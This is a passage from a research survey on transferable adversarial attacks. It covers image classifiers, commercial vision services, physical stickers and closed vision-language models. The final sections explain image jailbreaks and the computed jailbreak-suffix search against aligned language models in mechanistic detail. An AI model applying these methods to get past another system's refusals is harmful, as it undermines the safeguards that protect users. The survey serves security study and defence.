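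Dong and colleagues offer a second reason for the gain. Because steadier steps don't undo each other, the total change to the image is larger, though each pixel stays within its limit. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the larger change rather than from a better direction.

**Random resizing.** At each step, Xie and colleagues calculate the gradient on a randomly altered copy of the image:

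xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ℓ_A(T(xₜ; p))))

With probability p, the function T enlarges the image slightly and adds a randomly placed border of zeros; otherwise it leaves the image unchanged. In the experiments, p was 0.5, and an image 299 pixels wide became 330 pixels wide, including the border. A change that fools the surrogate only when every pixel is in an exact position stops working when T resizes or shifts the image. Over many steps, the attack therefore favors changes that work at several sizes and positions, which are more likely to affect a network that processes the image differently.

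*The Scissors Effect* (2026) reports that random resizing can make transfer worse when the surrogate is itself robust, and that resizing accounts for most of the harm from such alterations. According to the paper, earlier work had treated these alterations as broadly helpful however the surrogate was trained. An attacker therefore cannot assume that adding every published improvement will make an attack stronger.

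**Several surrogates.** An image that fools several models is less likely to depend on the quirks of any one of them. Suppose the attacker on classifier B has three surrogates, each of which agrees with B on 60% of inputs, independently of the others. The attacker moves each input in the direction indicated by most of the surrogates. The majority agrees with B on 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 64.8%, of inputs, so B's score shifts by about 30 instead of 20. If each surrogate agrees with B on only 55% of inputs, using five instead of one raises the shift from 10 to about 19, which exceeds B's margin of 15. There is no gain if the surrogates all differ from B on the same inputs.

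Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, introduced this method for large image models. For a targeted attack with the chosen label y*, they average the probabilities that the surrogates give to that label and minimise

−log(α₁ · J₁(x̂) + … + αₖ · Jₖ(x̂)) + λ · d(x, x̂)

where Jᵢ(x̂) is the probability surrogate i gives to y*, αᵢ is that surrogate's share in the average, and d measures the size of the change. They used five public networks and 100 images, and tested each network in turn as the target while the other four served as surrogates.

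Using several surrogates helped targeted attacks most. With one surrogate, at most 4% of the images got the chosen label from another network. With four, between 11% and 46% did, depending on the target. The changes to the images were also larger, averaging about 30 out of 255 compared with 23, but larger changes alone had not made the single-surrogate attack transfer. Untargeted attacks already transferred well from one surrogate, with success rates from 61% to 95%. Four surrogates raised this to between 94% and 100% with smaller changes.

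These untargeted rates are much higher than those in the table for Inception v3, largely because Liu and colleagues allowed much bigger changes. When they kept the average change below 2 out of 255, the attacks still fooled the surrogate but transferred poorly. They also found that attacks built on a different kind of network sometimes transferred to ResNets at least as well as attacks built on another ResNet, which is further evidence against judging similarity by design alone.

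Dong and colleagues found that it works better to average the surrogates' raw scores, before the networks turn them into probabilities:

l(x) = w₁ · l₁(x) + … + wₖ · lₖ(x)

Here lᵢ(x) is the list of raw scores from surrogate i, and wᵢ is that surrogate's weight in the average. With momentum and three surrogates, averaging raw scores fooled Inception v3 on 87.9% of images, compared with 83.3% for averaging probabilities and 81.9% for averaging losses. Against hardened networks, attacks built on six surrogates succeeded on 23% to 40% of images. The six always included two other hardened networks, so the attacker already had models closely related to the target.

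The momentum attack also won both attack tracks in a contest at a leading machine learning conference in 2017, according to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018). The organisers ran every attack image through every team's defence. Xie and colleagues later tested momentum and resizing together against the top defences and the official baselines. The average success rate was 73.0%, 6.6 percentage points higher than the winning attack's.

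Miller and Vosoughi found that attacks can transfer better from an undertrained surrogate than from a fully trained one. They kept the attack method the same and compared attacks built on copies of each surrogate saved after every pass through the training data. The networks were most accurate after 80 to 89 passes, but when the surrogate and the target were both ResNet18 networks, the attacks that transferred best came from copies saved after about 20 to 40. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, a momentum attack built on a fully trained ResNet18 reduced a separately trained ResNet18's accuracy to 15.6%. The same attack built on an undertrained copy reduced it to 2.2%.

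Miller and Vosoughi explain this by the complexity of the surrogate. Early in training, a network has learned the broad distinctions between categories but has fewer of the fine irregularities that can trap an attack. For most of the attacks they tried, the best copy was the same for every target, so an attacker could choose it by testing on other models of their own, without querying the target. The gain was less reliable on ImageNet. With DenseNet121 as the surrogate, undertraining cut one target's accuracy under attack from 17.1% to 5.3%, but with MobileNetV2 it made almost no difference and sometimes made the attack slightly worse.

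### One change for many images

All of these attacks calculate a new change for each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single change v that alters a network's answer on most images. If k(x) is the label the network gives to image x, they wanted

‖v‖ ≤ ξ and k(x + v) ≠ k(x) for at least a share 1 − δ of images

Their method starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of images one at a time. If v already changes an image's label, the method moves on to the next image. Otherwise it finds the smallest extra change that would push the image across the boundary into another label, adds this to v, and trims v to keep it within the budget ξ. It goes through the set repeatedly until v changes enough labels.

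When built from 10,000 images and limited to 10 out of 255 per pixel value, the change altered the labels of 78% to 94% of new images on the network it was built on. Across six network designs, a change built on one altered 39% to 74% of the labels on another. Changes built on two related networks, VGG-16 and VGG-19, transferred best, and each altered more than half of the labels on every other network.

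These rates count any change of label, including on images the network had already misclassified, so they aren't directly comparable with the other success rates. Still, universal changes probably transfer well for a similar reason to attacks on several surrogates. A change that has to work on thousands of images can't depend on the peculiarities of one. It also suits an attacker without access to the target model, who can calculate it once and add it to new pictures later.

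Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that retraining helped only a little. After they trained one network further on images that contained universal changes, a new universal change built against it succeeded 76.2% of the time, down from 93.7%. They also produced quite different universal changes for the same network by going through the images in a different order, so a defender who learned to recognise one would still face others.

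### Why separately trained models share faults

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. Designers favour nearly linear parts because they make networks easier to train. In such a network, small changes add up as they do in classifiers A and B, so an attack succeeds if its direction is roughly right and it is large enough. On this account, networks trained for the same task share faults because each resembles the linear classifier that the same data would produce, and that classifier's weights stay much the same when it learns from a different sample.

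Goodfellow and colleagues tested their theory on MNIST by building adversarial examples on a deep network and testing them on two simpler models, a linear classifier and a radial basis function network. The latter scores an input by its distance from a stored point and is far less linear. When the deep network and the linear classifier were both wrong, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the deep network and the radial basis function network. The difference fits the theory, though they accept that it does not explain every mistake that transfers.

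Later measurements count against the strict form of the linearity theory. A network built from common components divides the space of possible inputs into regions and computes a different linear function in each. If the theory were exactly right, an image and its adversarial version would lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lie in different regions, and that the network is less linear in the gradient-sign direction than in a random one. The paper concludes that this falsifies the theory's basic assumption. The result does rule out exact linearity, but a weaker version of the theory may still hold. A function made of many linear pieces can be nearly linear overall, and the number of pieces doesn't show how much the slope changes between them.

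Liu and colleagues raised another difficulty for the theory. On ImageNet, the gradients of different networks were almost at right angles to each other, so the networks did not seem to have similar weights in the sense the theory needs. But agreement too slight to notice in a comparison of gradients may still be enough for an attack to transfer when the change to each input is large. If A and B agree on only 51% of inputs, their gradients are also almost at right angles. A change of 0.01 per input then shifts B's score by just 2, but a change of 0.09, which is close to the average change of 23 out of 255 in many of Liu's tests, shifts it by 18 and passes the margin of 15.

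For small changes, the role of gradients can be written down directly. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the i-th entries in the gradients of the surrogate and the target, a one-step attack raises the target's loss by about

ε × (sign(a₁) · b₁ + … + sign(aₙ) · bₙ)

The sum is large when the target's gradient has large entries and the surrogate has the same signs in those places. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) explains transfer by these two factors and the surrogate's complexity, since a simpler surrogate has a smoother loss and gives the attacker a steadier direction. The results for undertrained surrogates mostly fit this account, but *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) finds that transfer early in training has causes of its own, which matter less later.

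A decision boundary is where a small change to the input changes a model's answer. To compare the boundaries of five networks, Liu and colleagues plotted how each one labelled altered versions of a single photograph of a fish. The boundaries around the correct label lined up well, but one network had a small hole inside its region where it alone gave a wrong answer. An attack that ends in such a hole will not transfer, which may be why many attacks that fit the surrogate too closely fail on other models.

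Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured boundaries more systematically and found that those of different models are close together in arbitrary directions, not only in adversarial ones. They also found that adversarial examples fill a space of about 25 dimensions, so an attacker can leave the correct region in many independent directions. Classifier A shows how this is possible. Changing each of its 10,000 inputs by 0.01 produces a change with a straight-line length of 1. There can be up to 44 directions, all at right angles to each other, in which a change of this length shifts A's score by at least 15. The more such directions two models have, the more likely they are to share some.

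The best-known explanation for the faults that models share traces them to the training data. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues argued that images contain faint patterns that people don't use but that help predict the label. Training a model only for accuracy does not discourage it from using these patterns. An adversarial change replaces one category's faint patterns with another's without altering anything a person would notice. On this account, separately trained models share the fault because they have learned the same patterns.

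In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image slightly so that an existing classifier mislabelled it, then recorded the wrong label as the correct one. To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled throughout, with dogs labelled as cats, for example. A new model trained on it still classified many ordinary images correctly, so the small alterations must have carried real information about the categories. This shows that networks can learn from such patterns, but not that every adversarial example consists of them.

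These explanations could fit together. Predictive patterns could explain why models depend on the same input features, near-linear behaviour could explain why small changes to many features add up, and complexity could explain why some surrogates are better than others at revealing what the models share. The explanation from data matters most for a developer who hides the weights. If the faults come from patterns in the data, retraining may not remove them, and an attacker needs similar data more than similar weights. The MNIST test is consistent with this, since networks trained on different data shared fewer faults. A developer with unusual, private data should then be better protected than one who trained on a public collection.

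Transfer can also fail completely, as it does in cases that Tramèr and colleagues constructed. They concluded that it may be possible to defend a model against transferred attacks even if it remains vulnerable to direct ones. Keeping the weights secret would help protect such a model.

### Shared ancestry and rising accuracy

Many developers fine-tune a published model, which means training it further on their own data, instead of training one from scratch. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, studied how this affects transfer. They compared pairs of image models trained independently, pairs in which one model was fine-tuned from the other, and pairs fine-tuned from a common ancestor. In each pair, the attacker used one model to attack the other without querying it.

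Zhang and colleagues measured transfer by comparing the target's accuracy under a transferred attack, a_b, with its accuracy under a direct attack, a_w:

γ = (a_b − a_w) / a_w

If a model keeps 40% accuracy under direct attack and 50% under a transferred one, γ is 0.25. If γ is zero or negative, the attacker does at least as well without the weights as with them. γ therefore roughly measures how much hiding the weights protects a model against a given attack.

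Attacks transferred better between models linked by fine-tuning than between independent ones. Fine-tuning also made models more resistant to direct one-step attacks, so a developer who tested only those attacks might think the model had become safer. The tests used small images and a one-step method, and the size of the effect may differ in other settings. But the result suggests that hiding fine-tuned weights gives less protection when the original model is public. The same concern applies to JBXKata005 and the public KataGo.

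It is less clear whether models come to share more faults simply by getting better. Two models that are each 95% accurate must give the same answer on at least 90% of ordinary inputs, and two that are each 99% accurate must agree on at least 98%. But adversarially altered inputs hardly ever occur in ordinary tests, so two models with perfect accuracy on those tests could still fail on entirely different adversarial examples.

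The experiments on image models do not show a simple link between accuracy and transfer. In Miller and Vosoughi's work, the best surrogates were usually less accurate than the finished networks. In tests by Xie and colleagues, hardened networks resisted most attacks built on ordinary ones, although all of them classified the unaltered images correctly. A model's training method and data seem to matter more than its accuracy.

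There are reasons to expect both more and less transfer between language models than between image models. Developers often fine-tune language models from the same published models and train them on overlapping text, which should make shared faults more likely. But an attacker has to replace whole words or parts of words, and the gradient predicts the effect of a replacement much less accurately than the effect of a slight change in a pixel. An attack on text can therefore fail even on the surrogate it was built on.

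## Attacks on image systems in commercial use and in the physical world

In most laboratory tests of transfer, the researchers had the target's weights but didn't use them. They usually also knew which images the target was trained on and which labels it could give. A company that sells image recognition discloses none of this, so attacks on its products show whether shared faults help a real outsider.

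### Commercial image classifiers

In 2016, Liu and colleagues tried their attacks on Clarifai, a company that sold image labelling over the internet. They knew nothing about its models or training data, and its labels differed from the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. They sent Clarifai 100 ordinary photographs and judged all the answers correct. They also sent 400 altered images, which they had made using only public neural networks, without querying Clarifai.

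Half of the altered images were untargeted, and most of these fooled Clarifai, though Liu and colleagues give no exact figure. The other half were meant to get a specific wrong label. Of the targeted images built on one network, 57% got labels unrelated to the photograph, and 2% got a label close to the chosen one. For targeted images built on four networks, the figures were 76% and 18%. For example, a photograph of a pug altered to be classified as a sea lion got "sea seal" and "ocean" among its labels. Clarifai returned several labels for each image, and the researchers decided by eye which were close enough, so the 18% depends on how strictly they judged the matches.

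ResNet-152, the one public network left out of the four-network attack, gave exactly the chosen label for 38% of the same images. The targeted success rate on Clarifai was about half that, even though Clarifai's label only had to be close to the chosen one.

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, reported much higher success rates on models hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google. Their attack was black-box but not zero-query, because they trained the surrogate on the target's own answers. They started with 100 to 150 images of handwritten digits, asked the target to label them, and trained a first surrogate on the results. They then made a new image from each old one:

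x_new = x + λ · sign(∇F_y(x))

Here y is the label the target gave to x, F_y is the surrogate's score for that label, and λ is the size of the step. The step follows the direction in which the surrogate's score changes fastest, so the target's labels for the new images help locate its decision boundaries. The attackers sent the new images to the target, retrained the surrogate and repeated the process. Each round doubles the number of images, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds. When the attackers tried random noise instead, the surrogate failed to learn.

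MetaMind's model misclassified 84.2% of the adversarial examples built using a surrogate copy of it. It still misclassified 78.7% when the starting images were 100 digits that the researchers had written on a laptop trackpad, even though that surrogate classified only 67% of ordinary digits correctly, compared with about 95% for the target. After 800 queries, the attack's success rates were 96.2% on Amazon's model and 88.9% on Google's.

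Papernot and colleagues had created these models themselves by uploading the MNIST digits to each service, which automatically trained a classifier on them. They didn't know the classifier's design, but they had chosen its task and training data. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) contrasts this with Google Cloud Vision, which Google trained on large amounts of its own data. Papernot and colleagues also made large changes to the images, at 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, or about three times the size of those in the MNIST test by Szegedy and colleagues.

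Papernot and colleagues also attacked digit classifiers that had been hardened by training on adversarial examples. When the training examples contained changes of 0.15 per pixel, an attack built on the surrogate with changes of 0.3 succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with 10.1% for a one-step attack that used the target's own gradient. When the training examples contained changes of 0.3, the surrogate attack succeeded only 1.3% of the time. Hiding the first classifier's weights would therefore have achieved little against this attacker, and the second classifier resisted the surrogate attack because of its training.

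### A larger test on cloud services

In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) tested four services that companies had trained on their own data: Google Cloud Vision, Amazon's Rekognition, and the image services of Alibaba and Baidu. They trained surrogates on about 5,000 ImageNet photographs in ten categories. They varied the surrogate, its training and the attack method to create 180 versions of the attack, and applied each to 200 photographs. They made all 36,000 altered images on their own machines and used the services' outputs only to measure success.

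Success is hard to define for such services because they can return several correct labels for one image. For a photograph of a baseball, Amazon's service returned "sports", "sphere" and "baseball", in decreasing order of confidence. Mao and colleagues therefore listed the acceptable labels for each category and ignored any label below a minimum confidence. They counted an image as misclassified if no acceptable label remained, and as matched if the service gave the same wrong label as the surrogate. The table shows the averages for attacks built on ResNet surrogates.

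| Service | Misclassified | Matched the surrogate's wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| Amazon | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 9.7% |

A service may return both the right and the wrong label for an image, so an image can be matched without being misclassified. Alibaba's second figure can therefore exceed its first. The misclassification rates include any errors the services would have made on the unaltered photographs. Mao and colleagues advise against ranking the companies by these results, which depend on the chosen categories and confidence limits.

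These are roughly the rates an attacker could expect after picking a method at random, and some methods did better than others. The one-step gradient method caused a misclassification rate about 7 percentage points higher than its repeated version did, which agrees with the laboratory results of Xie and colleagues for attacks without momentum. In a second task, the attackers tried to make three of the services mistake men's faces for women's or the reverse. Average success rates ranged from 2.8% to 11.7%.

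Several other laboratory findings did not hold. Earlier work had recommended simple surrogates, but among VGG networks, the one with 16 layers did better than those with 11, 13 or 19. No single design was best overall. Pretraining the surrogate on all of ImageNet made it about 5% more accurate and produced more matched labels but slightly fewer misclassifications. An attacker therefore can't choose the best surrogate just by looking for the one most similar to the target, because similarity can be defined in more than one way.

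Mao and colleagues also tried an attack that used no gradient. They changed every pixel value up or down by 0.1 at random and repeated this up to 1,000 times, until the picture fooled the surrogate. Google misclassified 39.1% of these noisy pictures, Baidu 36.7%, Alibaba 25.4% and Amazon 16.5%. All four rates are higher than the averages in the table. Mao and colleagues attribute this to the total size of the change, which is largest when every pixel moves by the full amount. Many calculated attacks change most pixels by less.

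This result makes transfer to commercial services harder to interpret. If random noise fools a service more often than the average calculated attack, some of the service's errors probably come from a general weakness with noisy pictures, not from specific faults it shares with the surrogate. The distinction hardly matters to an attacker who only wants a wrong answer. But noise is little use for producing a chosen label, and in the tests by Liu and colleagues it never did so on any of their five networks.

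### Printed patches and altered road signs

An attacker who uploads a file controls every pixel. An attacker who alters a physical object does not, because distance, light and camera angle all change the picture. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, dealt with this by making no attempt to hide the change. They designed a printed sticker that makes a classifier give a chosen label wherever the sticker appears in the scene. To find the patch p, they maximised an average over many pictures:

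E[log P(y* | A(p, x, l, t))]

Here A pastes the patch into photograph x at location l after a transformation t, such as a rotation. P is the probability that the classifier gives to the chosen label y*, and E averages it over many photographs, locations and transformations. When the researchers placed a "toaster" patch on a table, the classifier labelled the photograph a toaster with 99% confidence, though this is its confidence about one scene and not a success rate.

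Later papers differ on how much access this attack needed. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) says the patch worked in both white-box and black-box settings, while *PatchCleanser* (2021) classes the attack as white-box. Both can be right if the researchers had the weights of several networks, built a patch on some and tested it on another. In either case, the targets were research classifiers rather than products.

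An attacker can also use a patch that someone else made. Brown and colleagues point out that somebody could publish a patch on the internet for others to print. Anyone who printed it would need no weights, surrogate or queries, but the patch would still have to transfer to work on a hidden target.

Researchers have applied similar methods to road signs. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) describes earlier work in which black and white stickers made a sign classifier give the attackers' chosen wrong answers at high rates, in the laboratory and outdoors. The paper itself looks for one sticker that works in the same position on every sign, so that attackers don't have to calculate a new one for each.

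In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee stuck a short strip of black tape on a 35 mph speed-limit sign, lengthening the middle stroke of the 3. A Mobileye camera system in 2016 Tesla Model S and Model X cars read the sign as 85 mph, and the cruise control began to accelerate. The team had developed its methods on its own classifier, to which it had full access, and then tested altered signs on the camera, so the attack was black-box but not zero-query. The demonstration was limited to particular cars and does not give a success rate for road signs in general.

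McAfee found that the same tape did not fool a newer Mobileye camera. Newer Teslas no longer used Mobileye's system and did not appear to read speed-limit signs at the time. Mobileye objected that a person might also read the altered sign as 85. If so, the sign was not strictly an adversarial example, although the car's response was still dangerous.

The McAfee case also shows that an operator can't always catch an attacker by watching for suspicious queries. A car's owner can hold signs in front of its camera for as long as they like, and the manufacturer may never know. A new camera stopped this attack, but older cars kept the old camera.

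### Written labels and marker lines

Some attacks on image models need only pen and paper. In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI described one against CLIP, a model OpenAI had trained to match pictures with their captions. CLIP can classify a picture by choosing the closest match from a list of possible descriptions. When the researchers stuck a handwritten paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod with 99.7% confidence. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* calls this type of attack a "no-code exploit".

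CLIP probably learned this weakness from its training data, where words in a photograph often name the thing it shows, so reading them usually helps to choose the right caption. The researchers had full access to CLIP and found parts of the network that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. As with Pelrine's win at Go, finding the weakness took a lot of access, but exploiting it took almost none. Another model trained on similar data might have the same weakness, so an attacker can guess that it exists and try the attack without building a surrogate.

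In *Human-Producible Adversarial Examples* (2023), Khachaturov, Gao and colleagues had people draw attacks that software had designed. Their program chose where to place straight lines on a picture so that a version of YOLO, a widely used object detector, would fail. Four lines disrupted the detector in 54.8% of cases, and nine lines did so in 81.8%. The researchers then adjusted the method to tolerate inaccurate drawing and asked volunteers to copy the lines onto printed pictures with a marker.

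The program used a differentiable drawing method, so it could calculate how moving each line slightly would change the picture. Combined with the detector's gradient, this calculation shows which way to move the line. The volunteers needed no technical skill, but designing the lines normally requires a model's weights. These results show that people can carry out such attacks by hand, but they provide little evidence of how well the lines would work on a detector that the attacker had never seen.

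### Closed models that describe images

Newer commercial systems, called vision-language models or multimodal models, answer questions about pictures in ordinary language. They have no fixed list of labels, so an attacker usually tries to make them describe something that isn't in the picture.

Yinpeng Dong, who had led the work on momentum attacks, tested Google's chatbot Bard in 2023 with a different group of colleagues. They used public models to alter images, then sent the images to Bard. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that 22% of the images succeeded and that Bard rejected another 5%.

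Li and colleagues reported much higher rates. Their attack starts with two photographs: a source picture to alter and a target picture whose content the model should describe instead. As surrogates they used three public versions of CLIP, which turn a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. Pictures with similar content tend to have similar embeddings. The attack changes the source picture to maximise

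average over surrogates i of cos(fᵢ(crop(x + δ)), fᵢ(crop(z)))

where x is the source picture, δ the change, z the target picture and fᵢ(x) the embedding that surrogate i gives to x. The cosine, cos, is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. No pixel value may change by more than 16 out of 255.

At each of 300 steps, the program randomly crops each picture, keeping at least half of it, and enlarges the crop to full size. It then changes the source picture's pixels to make the embeddings of the two crops more alike. Because each crop covers a different area, parts of the source picture have to resemble the target picture by themselves.

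The attack's success depended on cropping. Without it, the attack transferred worst, even though the surrogates rated the whole altered picture as closer to the target picture. This is another case of fitting the surrogate too closely. Li and colleagues also examined failed images from earlier methods and found that the changes were spread almost evenly over the picture, with little recognisable detail. Commercial models often ignored these changes or described the result as "blurry" or "abstract". Success fell by about 40% when the attack used only one surrogate instead of several.

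The table shows the results for 100 pairs of pictures. For the second column, the researchers compared the model's descriptions of the altered picture and the target picture, and counted the attack as a success if their similarity score was above 0.3. For the other columns, they listed keywords for each target picture, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake", and checked how many the model's description of the altered picture matched.

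| Model | Similarity above 0.3 | At least one keyword | More than half | All keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 82% | 54% | 13% |
| GPT-4.5 | 95% | 82% | 53% | 15% |
| o1 | 94% | 83% | 67% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78% | 75% | 53% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 31% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37% | 30% | 16% | 3% |

The success rate of over 90% in the paper's title therefore refers to OpenAI's models and a lenient measure. Most of the descriptions contained something from the target picture, but few contained all of it. Even so, about half of the descriptions from three of OpenAI's and Google's models contained more than half of the keywords, and the attackers didn't have the weights of any of these models. The best earlier method that Li and colleagues tested reached 42% on GPT-4o by the lenient measure, and the method used on Bard reached 9%.

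o1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in text before it answers, and it did no better than GPT-4o. Li and colleagues suggest that the reasoning takes place only in text, after the model has already processed the picture, and that reasoning models may use the same vision components as their ordinary versions.

The attack also succeeded much more often when larger changes to the image were allowed. With a limit of 8 out of 255, it succeeded on 82% of images for GPT-4o, 46% for Gemini and 5% for Claude 3.5 by the lenient measure. With a limit of 4, it succeeded on 26%, 11% and 1%. The researchers built the images without using the target models, but they used a different step size for Claude 3.5 than for the others. If they chose that step size by looking at Claude's responses, the attack on Claude involved a small amount of tuning.

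### Newer attacks and newer models

Several teams have since improved the method and tried it on later models. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) introduces PRAF-Attack and compares it with Li and colleagues' method, M-Attack. The table gives the share of images that reached a similarity score of 0.8, a much stricter requirement than 0.3.

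| Model | M-Attack (2025) | PRAF-Attack (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.4% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.1% | 17.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 7.7% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 5.7% | 25.5% |
| Claude 4.6 | 9.3% | 25.0% |
| Claude 4.7 | 13.2% | 30.7% |

M-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o drops from 95% in the first study to 22.4% here, mainly because the requirement is stricter. When the required score rises to 0.9, the rate falls to 6.4%.

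GPT-5.4 resisted the older attack much better than GPT-4o did, but the newer attack made up most of the difference. Both attacks did slightly better on Claude 4.7 than on the earlier Claude 4.6. A model that resists one year's published attacks may therefore be vulnerable to the next year's, even if nobody learns more about its hidden weights.

Some of the progress comes from more varied surrogates. Li and colleagues used three models of the same general type. PRAF-Attack uses five, including a small public vision-language model and a model trained on images without captions. *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same five. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) attributes earlier failures to another form of overfitting, in which the attack fits each surrogate too closely because it compares only the output of that surrogate's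 final layer.

In *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for a single change that would make commercial models describe any picture as the same chosen thing. On pictures not used to build the change, their method outperformed the best earlier universal attack by 23.7% on GPT-4o and 19.9% on Gemini 2.0.

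Misreadings of this kind still occur in recent products. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows the ordinary browser versions of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 describing an altered image of a panda as a dog and an altered image of a pizza as elephants. The examples were selected, so they don't show how often the attack works. The paper's title calls the method "response-guided", which suggests that the attackers may have used a model's answers to improve the images.

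### Why misreadings transfer better than jailbreaks

An altered image can also jailbreak a vision-language model. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested whether one image could do this for many requests and many models. It covered more than 40 models with different vision components, language models and training data. The researchers could build image jailbreaks, but found it very difficult to make them transfer broadly.

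The researchers found that attacks transferred partially between models that started from identical weights and were then trained on additional data, or for longer on the same data. Transfer failed when one model was trained in one stage and the other in two. They conclude that how a model feeds visual information into its language component plays a critical part in transfer.

The attacks on GPT-4o and Gemini had a different goal, which explains why their results seem to conflict with this. An attacker who wants a model to describe a pizza as elephants is using a concept that every good vision model has to recognise. Models may store that concept differently, but they have all learned to connect certain shapes and textures with elephants. An attacker can therefore use a surrogate to add some of those features to the picture and expect another model to respond to them.

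No ordinary picture means "comply with this request". Whether a model complies depends on its language component and on how the developer trained it to refuse. To change this, the attacker has to find an image that happens to disturb that particular model, and nothing in ordinary training makes a second model react the same way.

A simplified model shows the difference. Suppose that the vision component turns a picture into a list of numbers v, and that a connecting layer multiplies v by a table of weights W before passing it to the language component. Two models share a vision component but have connecting layers W₁ and W₂. If an attack changes v by d, the language components receive changes of

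W₁d and W₂d

If d moves the picture towards the numbers typical of elephants, both models have learned to describe the result as elephants. But if d moves it towards numbers that no ordinary picture produces, nothing in training makes W₁ and W₂ respond to the result in the same way, so the attack can succeed on the first model and have an unrelated effect on the second.

An image also gives the attacker a lot of freedom, because a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers that can be changed. There may be many ways to make one model comply, most of which work only on that model. The 2024 study gives this as a possible reason for its failures. An attacker who wants to change a model's description of an image has the same freedom, but the target picture narrows the options by providing a recognisable goal.

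If this explanation is right, an image jailbreak should transfer better when it works by changing what the model recognises. *Jailbreak in Pieces* (2023) describes roughly this type of attack, combining harmless-looking text with an image that the vision component recognises as forbidden content. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reports that one such image could work with several text prompts, and that a model jailbroken once continued to produce harmful answers. A fair test would compare this kind of image with an unrestricted one on the same hidden models.

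Different methods and measures could also explain part of the difference. Li and colleagues count a description as a success if it moderately resembles the intended one, whereas a jailbreak has to overcome a refusal. The 2024 study also came before the recent improvements in image attacks. Most of the older methods that Li and colleagues retested made GPT-4o describe the chosen content less than 10% of the time, and someone who saw only those results might have concluded that targeted misreadings don't transfer either. The failure to find a transferable jailbreak with the methods of 2024 is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

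Two later demonstrations leave open whether an image jailbreak built without any contact with a closed model will work on that model. Zimmerman (2026), in *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards*, reports that altered images nearly doubled the number of harmful responses, but the only model the article names is BLIP-2, whose weights are public. *Mosaic* (2026) attacks closed commercial models with altered images and text together, but its method sends each version to the target and uses the response to decide whether to revise it.

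## Attacks on language models

Researchers have found it hard to make image jailbreaks transfer from open models to closed ones, but they have had more success with text. Some use a program to find text that makes an open model comply, then send that text to a closed model. Others write prompts by hand, which requires no gradients and often no surrogate model.

Either kind of attack is zero-shot only if the attacker sends it to the target unchanged. Many published success rates include attempts in which the attacker read the target's replies and tried again.

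### Suffixes computed on open models

The best-known computed attack on language models comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023). The researchers left the forbidden request unchanged and added a suffix, a short piece of text that usually looks like nonsense. They wanted one suffix that would work after any request.

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Developers train it so that a harmful request makes the opening of a refusal likely. Zou and colleagues looked for a suffix s that makes an agreeable opening likely instead, by minimising

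loss(s) = −log P(agreeable opening | request + s)

P is the product of the probabilities of the opening's tokens. If the opening has ten tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.5, P is about 0.001 and the loss is 6.9. If the suffix raises each probability to 0.9, P rises to about 0.35 and the loss falls to 1.1.

The search covers only the opening of the reply because a model that has begun to agree usually continues, and because a harmful request has many possible answers. The opening also has to restate the request, or the search might find a suffix that makes the model agree to do something else, such as tell a joke.

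With a suffix of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, there are 640,000 ways to replace a single token. Trying them all at every step would take too long, so Zou and colleagues used the gradient to shortlist the 256 most promising replacements for each position. They picked 512 of these 5,120 replacements at random, ran the model on each modified suffix, and kept the best. The gradient is a poor predictor of a replacement's effect, but it only had to produce a useful shortlist.

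The program repeated this 500 times, running the model on about 256,000 candidate suffixes for a single request. On a commercial service, an attacker would have to send all those prompts to the operator and would have no gradient to produce the shortlist.

To find a suffix that worked on many requests, Zou and colleagues added up the losses for 25 requests, bringing in each new request only once the suffix worked on the earlier ones. They also added up the losses for several models, for the same reason that attackers on image classifiers use several surrogates. Their surrogates were two sizes of Vicuna and, for one suffix, two sizes of Guanaco as well. All four are public models that other researchers had fine-tuned from Meta's LLaMA.

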